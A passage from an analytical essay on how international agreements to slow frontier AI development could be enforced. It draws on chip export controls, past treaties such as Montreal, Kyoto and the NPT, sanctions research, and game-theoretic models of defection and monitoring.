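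Enforcement has also been slow. Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and had reached no public conclusion by December 2026. Lau and colleagues summarise New York Times reporting that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. A lab that needed only a six-month lead could have won, and released its model, before anyone cut off its supplier.

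Until November 2026, firms in Singapore and several neighbouring countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them, as Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

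Commerce's November rule is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The limit is about 760 H100s by the rule's own measure of performance. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so it would exceed the limit many times over. Splitting the work among connected sites doesn't avoid the limit, because the rule counts them together, according to Holland & Knight. If a data centre won't identify its customers, the exporter has to assume that it needs a licence.

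Under the rule, an operator may need a licence to start serving a Chinese customer with chips it has already installed, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. This is unusual for export law and would be a useful model for an agreement, because permission depends on how the chips are used as well as where they are. But it only works if operators abroad obey American rules.

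By early December, three bills to tighten chip controls had won approval for inclusion in Congress's annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, the MATCH Act would restrict sales of the equipment to make them, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to have a way of showing whether they had been diverted. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder measure from the same package. Support grew after the scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Nvidia has since said that it will require some overseas data centres to use a tracking tool.

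An enforcer needs to know where a chip is before it can cut off the power or send inspectors, and tracking would provide the location. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose a tracking requirement and lets the department choose periodic inspections over electronic location checks. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

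## What have treaties done to members that left or broke the rules?

American chip controls work abroad only where other governments help enforce them, so limits that bind labs in several countries would probably need a treaty. No court can force an unwilling state to pay a fine for breaking a treaty. In the past, the other members have stopped trading with the state that broke it, withheld aid or put up with the breach.

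### Do treaties need penalties?

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that penalties matter little. They assume that governments tend to keep the treaties they sign. A state helps to negotiate the terms and can stay out if it dislikes them. Once it has joined, its officials follow the rules as a matter of routine, and anyone who wants to break them has to win an argument first. They admit that nobody can prove this assumption with statistics. It is hard to know, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for Turkey's border against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

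One view is that states rarely break treaties on purpose. More often, the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to comply, or the economic changes the treaty requires take longer than planned. Sanctions do nothing about these causes, and governments seldom use them because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. On this view, clearer rules, financial help and openness about what each member is doing should work better.

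Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals. It may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose what their treaties require. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979, for instance, left the United States and the Soviet Union free to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent.

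Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut them by 5 percent, the threat of a trade war lasting two periods deters cheating. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened trade war has to last longer. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

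### What evidence could settle the dispute?

Compliance rates can't settle the debate, because both sides expect them to be high. A better test is whether agreements that became stricter over time also increased their penalties, as Downs and colleagues would predict. World trade fits this prediction. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost fifty years. When they adopted much stricter rules in 1994, they also made retaliation nearly automatic. This shows that governments believed stricter rules needed stronger enforcement, though they could have been mistaken.

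The evidence on why members break treaties counts against Chayes and Chayes, at least for treaties that are burdensome to keep. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan built a cruiser 20 percent larger than it had announced, and neither vague wording nor a lack of money explains that. In trade, governments have mostly broken the rules to protect domestic industries that demanded it. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and gave its members enough time, yet members with more capable governments did not comply better.

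The rules on oil tankers come fairly close to the best test of a penalty, in which nothing else changes. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit by a factor of three to thirty or more. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that had no certificate for them. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, much more than the usual fine. Almost every owner installed the tanks, although they were expensive and left less room for cargo.

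Supporters of the Chayes view credit the easier inspections, while Downs and colleagues stress the threat of detention. The rule, the inspections and the penalty all changed together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most. I suspect they depended on each other. An inspector can spot a missing tank far more easily than a discharge at sea, and the ship is already in port, where it can be detained. A limit on large data centres would likewise be easier to enforce than a limit on research, because violations would be easier to see.

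A pacing agreement would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would require the leading countries to give up large gains. Their argument therefore applies to the agreement's central limit on speed. Chayes and Chayes's argument is more helpful for disputes about what counts as safety research, where a member may honestly have misread the rules.

### The ozone treaty

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could keep using CFCs, which were cheap and worked well in refrigerators and air conditioners, and would still benefit from everyone else's cuts.

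The Montreal Protocol's written penalty applied mainly to countries that hadn't joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by 1990, and later stopped selling CFCs to them and buying certain products containing CFCs from them. The threat to South Korea's exports of refrigerators and air-conditioned cars was reportedly an important reason it joined in 1992.

China and India had little interest in joining without financial help, since they expected to need millions of new refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the extra costs of poorer countries. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Every UN member state eventually joined the treaty, and none has withdrawn.

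The treaty may have been less of an achievement than this suggests. Downs and colleagues call it shallow and note that most of the emission cuts came before ratification. American estimates from the late 1980s put the cost of the cuts to the United States at about $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at over $1 trillion even if no other country acted. A country with those payoffs needs no penalty to make the cuts, so the trade ban and the fund mattered more for countries that would have gained by staying out.

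Members that broke the rules were treated gently. In 1995 Russia said it could not end CFC production on time. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made financial help depend on its progress, and it closed its last CFC factories in 2000. Russia lacked money, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but its trading partners could also put pressure on it.

In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell within about a year. No member imposed trade penalties on China. The covert breach took more than five years to detect even though air monitoring stations can pick up CFCs from thousands of kilometres away, and a secret training run leaves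 no such trace.

### How Canada avoided the Kyoto penalty

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its average annual greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. In 2009 they were about 17 percent above the 1990 level. Canada could still have complied by buying emission credits from other countries, which its environment minister, Peter Kent, said would cost about C$14 billion. It left the protocol instead and avoided that cost.

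Under the written penalty, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 percent of it, so emitting 100 tonnes too many would reduce its next allowance by 130. But each country negotiated its own next target, so one that owed 130 tonnes could ask for an allowance 130 tonnes larger. A country could also refuse a second target, as Japan and Russia did.

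Canada avoided the Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing its emissions target by withdrawing, which any member could do on a year's notice. It gave notice on 15 December 2011, so its withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of the period in which it had to meet the target. Other governments criticised the decision, but none imposed sanctions, and Canada joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without difficulty.

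The countries that kept their Kyoto targets all met them, some by buying credits. Several former communist countries needed little effort because their industries had collapsed after 1990. This perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how well the penalty worked, since the member that most needed deterring had left.

### North Korea's bomb

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985. Breaking or leaving the treaty would let it build a weapon that could protect its government from invasion and give it bargaining power over much richer countries. The treaty contains no penalty for leaving. A member can withdraw on three months' notice if it tells the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach to the Council, which decides what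 to do.

In early 1993 the inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and gave notice in March that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States offered it fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, so giving notice got North Korea a better deal than simply staying in the treaty had.

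The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. The inspectors' agency referred the matter to the Security Council in February, but China opposed sanctions and the Council took no action.

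North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. This was three years and nine months after the withdrawal and more than 13 years after the dispute over the plutonium. The Council did not ban most of North Korea's main exports until 2016 and 2017. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions. North Korea now has an estimated 50 warheads.

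Sanctions came too late to deny North Korea the bomb. An earlier response would have been unpopular with China and also risky, because North Korean artillery can hit Seoul. Despite the weak response, no other state has left the NPT, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). This may be because few other governments want a bomb that badly.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

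The economist Scott Barrett asked in the 1990s which treaties states would keep if nobody could force them to. His answer was those that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, given how the remaining members would react.

In a simple version of his model, ten identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Cutting costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. A country that cuts alone loses 3. If all ten cut, each gains 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. Treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group, so they cut only if there are enough of them for the shared benefit to cover the cost.

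| Members | What each member gets | What a member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |

With three members, one departure ends the treaty, because the remaining two would each get only 4 from cuts that cost them 5. Every member therefore stays. With four or more, the others would keep cutting after one left, and the leaver would benefit without making cuts itself. Members therefore leave until three remain.

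In general, if a cut costs c and brings every country b, the stable number of members is c/b, rounded up to a whole number. If a cut costs 19 instead of 5, the stable number is ten and every country joins. But each then gains only 1, so the treaty achieves almost nothing. Barrett found that, in models like this, a treaty attracts many members only when cooperation adds little.

A trade ban can change this. Suppose an outsider saves 3 by not cutting its pollution but loses 0.5 for each member that stops trading with it. It stays out if there are five members, because it loses only 2.5, but joins if there are seven, because it would lose 3.5. Its joining makes the ban harsher for the next outsider. A treaty could use this tipping point by taking effect only once seven countries had signed. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule and took effect after 11 countries with at least two-thirds of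 the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

Members must also be willing to carry out the ban, even though they lose trade too. In the ozone case, the ban protected their own manufacturers from competitors that still used cheap CFCs.

### The climate club

The economist William Nordhaus applied the same idea to climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club keep the price of carbon emissions at or above an agreed level and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members to make staying out expensive. A flat tariff is simpler than one based on how much carbon went into each product.

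Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join a club at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100, the club was well short of full membership even with a 10 percent tariff. The penalty for staying out had to be larger when the club required more of its members, as Downs and colleagues would predict.

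The threat is credible in Nordhaus's model because a small tariff can benefit the countries that charge it. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the cost. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs, which is optimistic when the outsider is a large economy like China or the United States.

### Harsh penalties keep some states from joining

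Nordhaus's tariff makes it expensive to stay out of the agreement. A penalty that applies only to members discourages states from joining, because they can avoid it by never signing.

A large penalty for leaving can keep a state from joining at all. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a state in normal times, but there is a one in five chance that a country outside the agreement will start to catch up, in which case the state would lose 20 by staying in. If the penalty for leaving is 10, the state would leave in that case and accept the penalty. Its average result is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so it joins. If the penalty is 25, the state would stay in and lose 20. Its average result is then 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, so it doesn't join. The penalty of 10 would still deter a member that hoped to gain 5 by leaving for no good reason.

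Governments often write treaties with no penalty at all. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) studies a random sample of more than 200 agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of the same book, reports that almost half of the agreements on economics and human rights contain formal punishments, but far fewer of those on security and the environment do. An AI agreement would have more in common with the security and environmental agreements.

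States may still punish a breach informally, so the lack of a penalty clause doesn't prove that a member can leave without consequences. States also bargain over how hard leaving should be. According to Timothy Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), agreements among many states are more likely to be easy to leave than agreements between two. This is a problem for AI, because a treaty between only the United States and China could be strict, but other countries would remain free to host a lab.

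Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that are unlikely to defect, so that members could accept deeper commitments and stronger penalties. They admit that nobody knows how often states have to choose between a strict agreement and one with many members. The Montreal Protocol avoided the choice by combining a trade ban with payments, but complying with it cost little compared with the economic benefits countries might give up by slowing AI.

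### How much notice should a leaver give?

A right to withdraw makes it safer to join a treaty, and 70 percent of the agreements in Koremenos's sample have a withdrawal clause. Nineteen percent have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend its duties for a time without leaving. Only about 6 percent have neither clause and no end date. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, international law presumes that members can't leave unless the members intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Helfer wrote in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) that he knew of no treaty that expressly forbids withdrawal.

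Most withdrawal clauses require notice. During the notice period, the leaver must still follow the rules, and the other members can try to change its mind or prepare for its departure. Koremenos found longer notice periods in agreements whose members have more to gain by cheating. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements have them. A state may accept a delay on its own exit because it also wants warning of everyone else's. States also preferred the kinds of clause they had signed before, which is a reason to use a familiar kind in an AI agreement.

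Finke proposes that members of an AI agreement give four months' notice before leaving. His proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in training, but that other countries could still build frontier systems. He worries that an outsider could obtain enough chips to catch up and start building a data centre. No one had built one that size in less than about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it ended.

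Four months' notice would be shorter than most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied in 2010 require. It is at the 28th percentile. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He would also end the agreement's first phase after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

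His notice period protects members from outsiders, and it would also weaken the incentive to leave. In the worked example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing was worth 5 and a race from an even start was worth 4. If the leaver keeps to the limits until its notice runs out, and the others use those months to prepare, nobody gets a head start, so the leaver would get 4 instead of 5. Inspectors would have to stay until the last day, because a state that has given notice has little reason to protect its reputation for compliance.

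A covert breach should also carry a much larger penalty than leaving openly. If the penalties were equal, a state that wants to race would do better to break the limits in secret and give no warning.

Under the general law of treaties, leaving ends a state's future duties but doesn't cancel those it already has. Canada avoided its penalty because the penalty would have arisen only after the period ended, when Canada was no longer a member. An AI agreement could also include a clause that makes the penalty due on the day of the breach and keeps it binding after withdrawal. Investment treaties already have similar clauses. For example, the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

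### What would be different for AI?

An AI agreement would need few members at first, because most frontier labs are in the United States and China. That should make it easier to negotiate and to see who has left, but it also makes each departure more serious. Both countries would know that if one left, the other would almost certainly stop complying too, as in Barrett's three-member treaty, so neither could hope to race while the other held back.

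Dependence on shared suppliers also helps deter defection. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and they rely on machines from one Dutch manufacturer, ASML. If the governments that control these supplies joined, they could refuse to sell to outsiders, as the ozone treaty's members did with CFCs. That threat would be strong against a smaller country that wanted to host a defecting lab, weaker against China, which has its own chipmakers, and weakest against the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. A fund could also help with smaller countries, for instance by giving them cheap access to existing AI systems as long as they stayed out of the race.

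The biggest difference between the ozone treaty and an AI agreement is how quickly a country could gain by not complying. A country that stayed out of the ozone treaty saved a little money and lost trade each year, so the others could change its mind at any time. Breaking an AI agreement might give a country a lasting lead within months. Suppose that lead is worth 20 units and a trade ban costs the country 3 units a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the ban would have to last more than 11 years to cancel the gain. The countries imposing it would have to stay united for that long, which those sanctioning North Korea failed to do.

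The gain from defecting might also be impossible to reverse. Canada could have rejoined Kyoto and cut its emissions later, but a state can't unlearn how to build a more capable AI system. The Security Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea until after its first nuclear test, which came over 13 years after the country's first dispute with inspectors. With AI, there might be less time to respond than the four months' notice that Finke proposes.

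## What could states do to a country that breaks an AI agreement?

A lab that breaks an agreement may have its government's support. Officials who want the lead for military or economic reasons could waive the lab's fines, supply it with more chips or mislead foreign inspectors. In the two-lab example, a fine of 4 deters a lab that gains 2. But if the government gains 10 from the lab's lead, it has no reason to collect the fine, and could return the money as a subsidy. Every penalty that depends on a national regulator then stops working, and only other states can respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats well-resourced states as the main threat to such an agreement.

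Outsiders would struggle to prove that a government had ordered a breach, but a treaty can avoid that problem by making each member responsible for any breach within its borders. The fullest draft of an AI treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require each state to prevent forbidden research by anyone in its jurisdiction. If a company in one country hired someone in a second to do this research on chips in a third, all three governments would have broken the treaty.

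### From a written question to the use of force

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. Their draft bans training runs above a fixed amount of computing and puts clusters of more than about 16 top-end chips under inspection. The response to a suspected breach has four stages:

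1. A member tells another what it suspects. The accused must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation fails to satisfy, an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, looks into the matter. It can call an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.
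4. As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so on this wording the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. A member with credible evidence may take Protective Actions without asking the Council, which reviews them afterwards. Oddly, a member would need its rival's consent to inspect a data centre but not to attack one. Under the draft, members should try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions, unless there is no time.

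Scher and colleagues write the threat of force into the treaty because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because the text can then limit how members use force. An attacker must explain publicly what it is doing, keep the action proportionate, take no territory and stop when the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate. I would not rely on that promise, since the country under attack would already have broken the treaty.

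The legal basis is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. The attack may not have worked well either. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme with far more resources.

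A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Complying would leave a country without the hardware to race, so one that leaves in order to race has a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty.

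### How often do sanctions work?

Nearly every proposal puts economic sanctions before force. The best-known count of how often sanctions work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They studied 204 episodes, most since the First World War, and judged that sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in 70, or 34 percent.

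The success rate depended on what the sanctioning country wanted. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the aim was a modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner. They succeeded in 31 percent of attempts to weaken another country's military and 21 percent of attempts to stop a military adventure. Getting a country to give up a lead in AI would be much closer to these military aims than to freeing a prisoner.

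The 34 percent figure may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases. He thought that force or the threat of it had settled 18 of them. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left five successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 cases.

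Elliott replied that Pape had asked whether sanctions can replace force, while she and her co-authors had asked whether sanctions help. The higher figure is relevant to an AI agreement if members are willing to back sanctions with something stronger. If sanctions are all they have, Pape's very low figure is more relevant.

Both counts include some cases in which the threat alone worked, but they probably miss many others. A government that expects to give in under sanctions does better to give in beforehand, so sanctions fall mostly on governments determined to resist. Daniel Drezner (2003) tested this in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, using disputes in which the United States had threatened sanctions over trade, labour standards or the environment. Many ended before sanctions began, and those produced larger concessions than the disputes in which sanctions followed.

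Nicholas Miller found the same pattern with nuclear weapons, a case much closer to AI. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) examined which countries sought nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that required cuts in aid to countries seeking the technology for a bomb, which made the American threat of sanctions more believable. After that, countries that relied heavily on the United States for trade and protection rarely started a weapons programme. The governments that did start one were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

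The threat worked on South Korea, which depended on the United States. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of its nuclear power stations and its alliance with the United States, and South Korea cancelled the deal in January 1976.

Dependent states also had American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of sanctions deterred them. Still, an AI treaty should probably threaten sanctions before anyone breaks it, because sanctions rarely reverse a programme that a government has already decided to pursue. The threat can also fail. Western governments warned Russia of severe sanctions for months before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia invaded anyway, and kept fighting after they froze around $300 billion of its reserves.

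### How much do the United States and China depend on each other?

By Miller's reasoning, sanctions should deter a country such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates from hosting a defecting lab. Such a country depends on American chips, has much to lose, and has no realistic way of winning the race alone. China would be harder to deter, and the United States harder still.

China sold about $440 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, equal to a little over 2 percent of China's economic output. A complete trade ban would cost China less than that, because Chinese factories import some of the parts they use and could sell some of the goods elsewhere. The United States could also freeze China's holdings of US government debt, roughly $700 billion at the end of 2025, though other governments might then hesitate to lend to the United States.

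China can also hurt the United States, as it did in 2025. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. In May, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. In October, China announced much wider controls, and the next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October the two presidents agreed a one-year truce, under which China suspended the new controls and the United States suspended a rule extending its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

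Each government had found something the other badly needed, and both backed down within three weeks. That is encouraging if the aim is to make both fear a breach, but less so if one of them has to keep sanctions going for years after a breach, because the defector can retaliate with its own. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to China, and American sanctions would cost China 12 and the United States 3. The threat should deter China. But if China can retaliate at an extra cost of 9 to the United States, the sanctions cost the United States 12 in all, and China may reasonably doubt that the United States would impose them.

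Reputation adds some deterrence. Finke thinks it would be the main reason for great powers to comply if they had no way to switch off each other's chips. He says a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, but he is uncertain whether they would.

### Data centres that a rival can switch off

If sanctions are slow and easy to counter, the two countries could prepare a faster response. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes this approach. Its six authors want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In their scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

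*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and let the other check. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it. Each could hold an off-switch for the other's new data centres, or each could build them in a third country where its rival could reach them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

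This measure is a form of denial rather than punishment. The deal would let both countries keep adding chips, so without the measure a defector could use everything it had built during the years of restraint. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that adding computing power is good while the countries cooperate, as long as they have prepared for a breakdown.

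I think the most serious objection to threatening a country's data centres comes from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles expects missiles in return. By the same logic, if each side can destroy the other's data centres, neither will, because it would lose its own. The threat therefore protects both sides' data centres, even if one side has broken the deal.

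Suppose the United States defects and pulls ahead. China can race, or it can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return. If China's data centres are worth 40 and it still has a one in five chance of winning a prize worth 100, racing is worth 60 to China. Destroying the American data centres is worth nothing to China, and may not stop the United States, which could have copied its models elsewhere first. China would therefore race, and the United States would know that in advance.

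China would choose destruction only if it feared an American victory more than the loss of its own computing power. If an American victory were worth −100 to China, racing would be worth 40 + 20 − 80 = −20, and destruction would be the better choice as long as it prevented that victory. The threat is therefore credible when the stakes are high enough, but China would have to believe they were that high before the United States had won, and the United States would have to know that China believed it. The switches would work better if a country could disable a defector's chips without losing its own, for example because a neutral body held both switches and used only one.

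*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan leaves out half of the deal. The plan details how each side could see and destroy the other's computing power, but barely covers how they would make decisions together. That matters for enforcement because someone has to decide whether an unexplained training run is a breach before either side destroys anything.

The verification equipment is not ready either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that, by the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist and work on some of the core ones has not begun. The scenario gives the two countries about three years to go from prototypes to monitoring nearly all the world's AI computing power. Friedman adds that the plan treats Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, as a side issue.

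A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes an estimate, apparently the authors', that a secret project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning. They think these odds make cheating not worth trying. The reader replies that China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. This is a fair point about motives, but the deal would also slow China's declared projects, which are far larger than anything it could hide.

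### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI would face the threat of preventive sabotage by its rivals. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to an attack on a data centre. The three argue that large AI projects are so easy to disrupt that the great powers already face this threat.

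If that is right, a country that breaks an agreement gains little, because its rivals will stop it before it finishes. The threat is also more credible than Plan A's in one way, since a state could carry out covert sabotage without automatically losing its own data centres.

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, briefly lists problems that critics at several research institutes have raised. A state may not be able to tell how far along its rival is. It is also unclear which step should trigger a response, responding could escalate the conflict, and AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways.

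The lack of a clear trigger is the hardest of these problems to fix without an agreement. Suppose a rival's success would do a country 100 units of harm, while sabotage and the retaliation it provokes would do 20. The country should act once it thinks the rival has more than a 20 percent chance of success. The rival does not know that threshold and can advance in small steps, none of which looks worth a crisis. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but here a country would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence, against a company that might only be training a better coding assistant.

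Supporters reply that MAIM describes a danger that exists anyway, and that states could build agreements and inspections on top of it. I find the second point stronger. A published limit on training would be a much clearer line than a "bid for dominance", and inspections would show who had crossed it. But this also implies that sabotage is a poor substitute for an agreement. If rivals sabotage projects on suspicion alone, they may hit countries that keep to their limits as well as those that don't, which gives countries less reason to comply.

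### How closely would two rivals have to watch each other?

If one country secretly resumes development, the other can respond by resuming too, without sanctions or sabotage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out when the threat of this response is enough to hold two countries to a pause. His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research.

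He starts with four payoffs. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control if the two stay level. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

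| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. A country that advances alone gets a payoff of 3.2 if its rival never responds in time. Without monitoring, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each.

If a country finds out in time that its rival is cheating, it can restart its own programme and get 1.0, or keep waiting and get 0.6, so its threat to restart is credible. In general, the threat is credible if restarting recovers more strategic value (here 1.2) than it loses through extra development and danger (here 0.8). If a race between the two were more than about 53 percent likely to end in catastrophe, the country would rather let its rival win, and the rival could cheat without fear of a restart.

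A cheat that gets caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. If q is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating does not pay as long as

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

The amount of monitoring this takes depends on the response window, w. For a breach by the follower, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. If inspectors make findings at an average rate of m per month, the chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). Let C be the payoff when both pause, T the payoff from cheating successfully and R the payoff from a race. Monitoring deters cheating if

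m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = 0.383.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag, because it has less to learn from the paused leader as the gap closes. An m of about 0.032 is then enough. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation, but they would have a 32 percent chance of finding one within 12 months.

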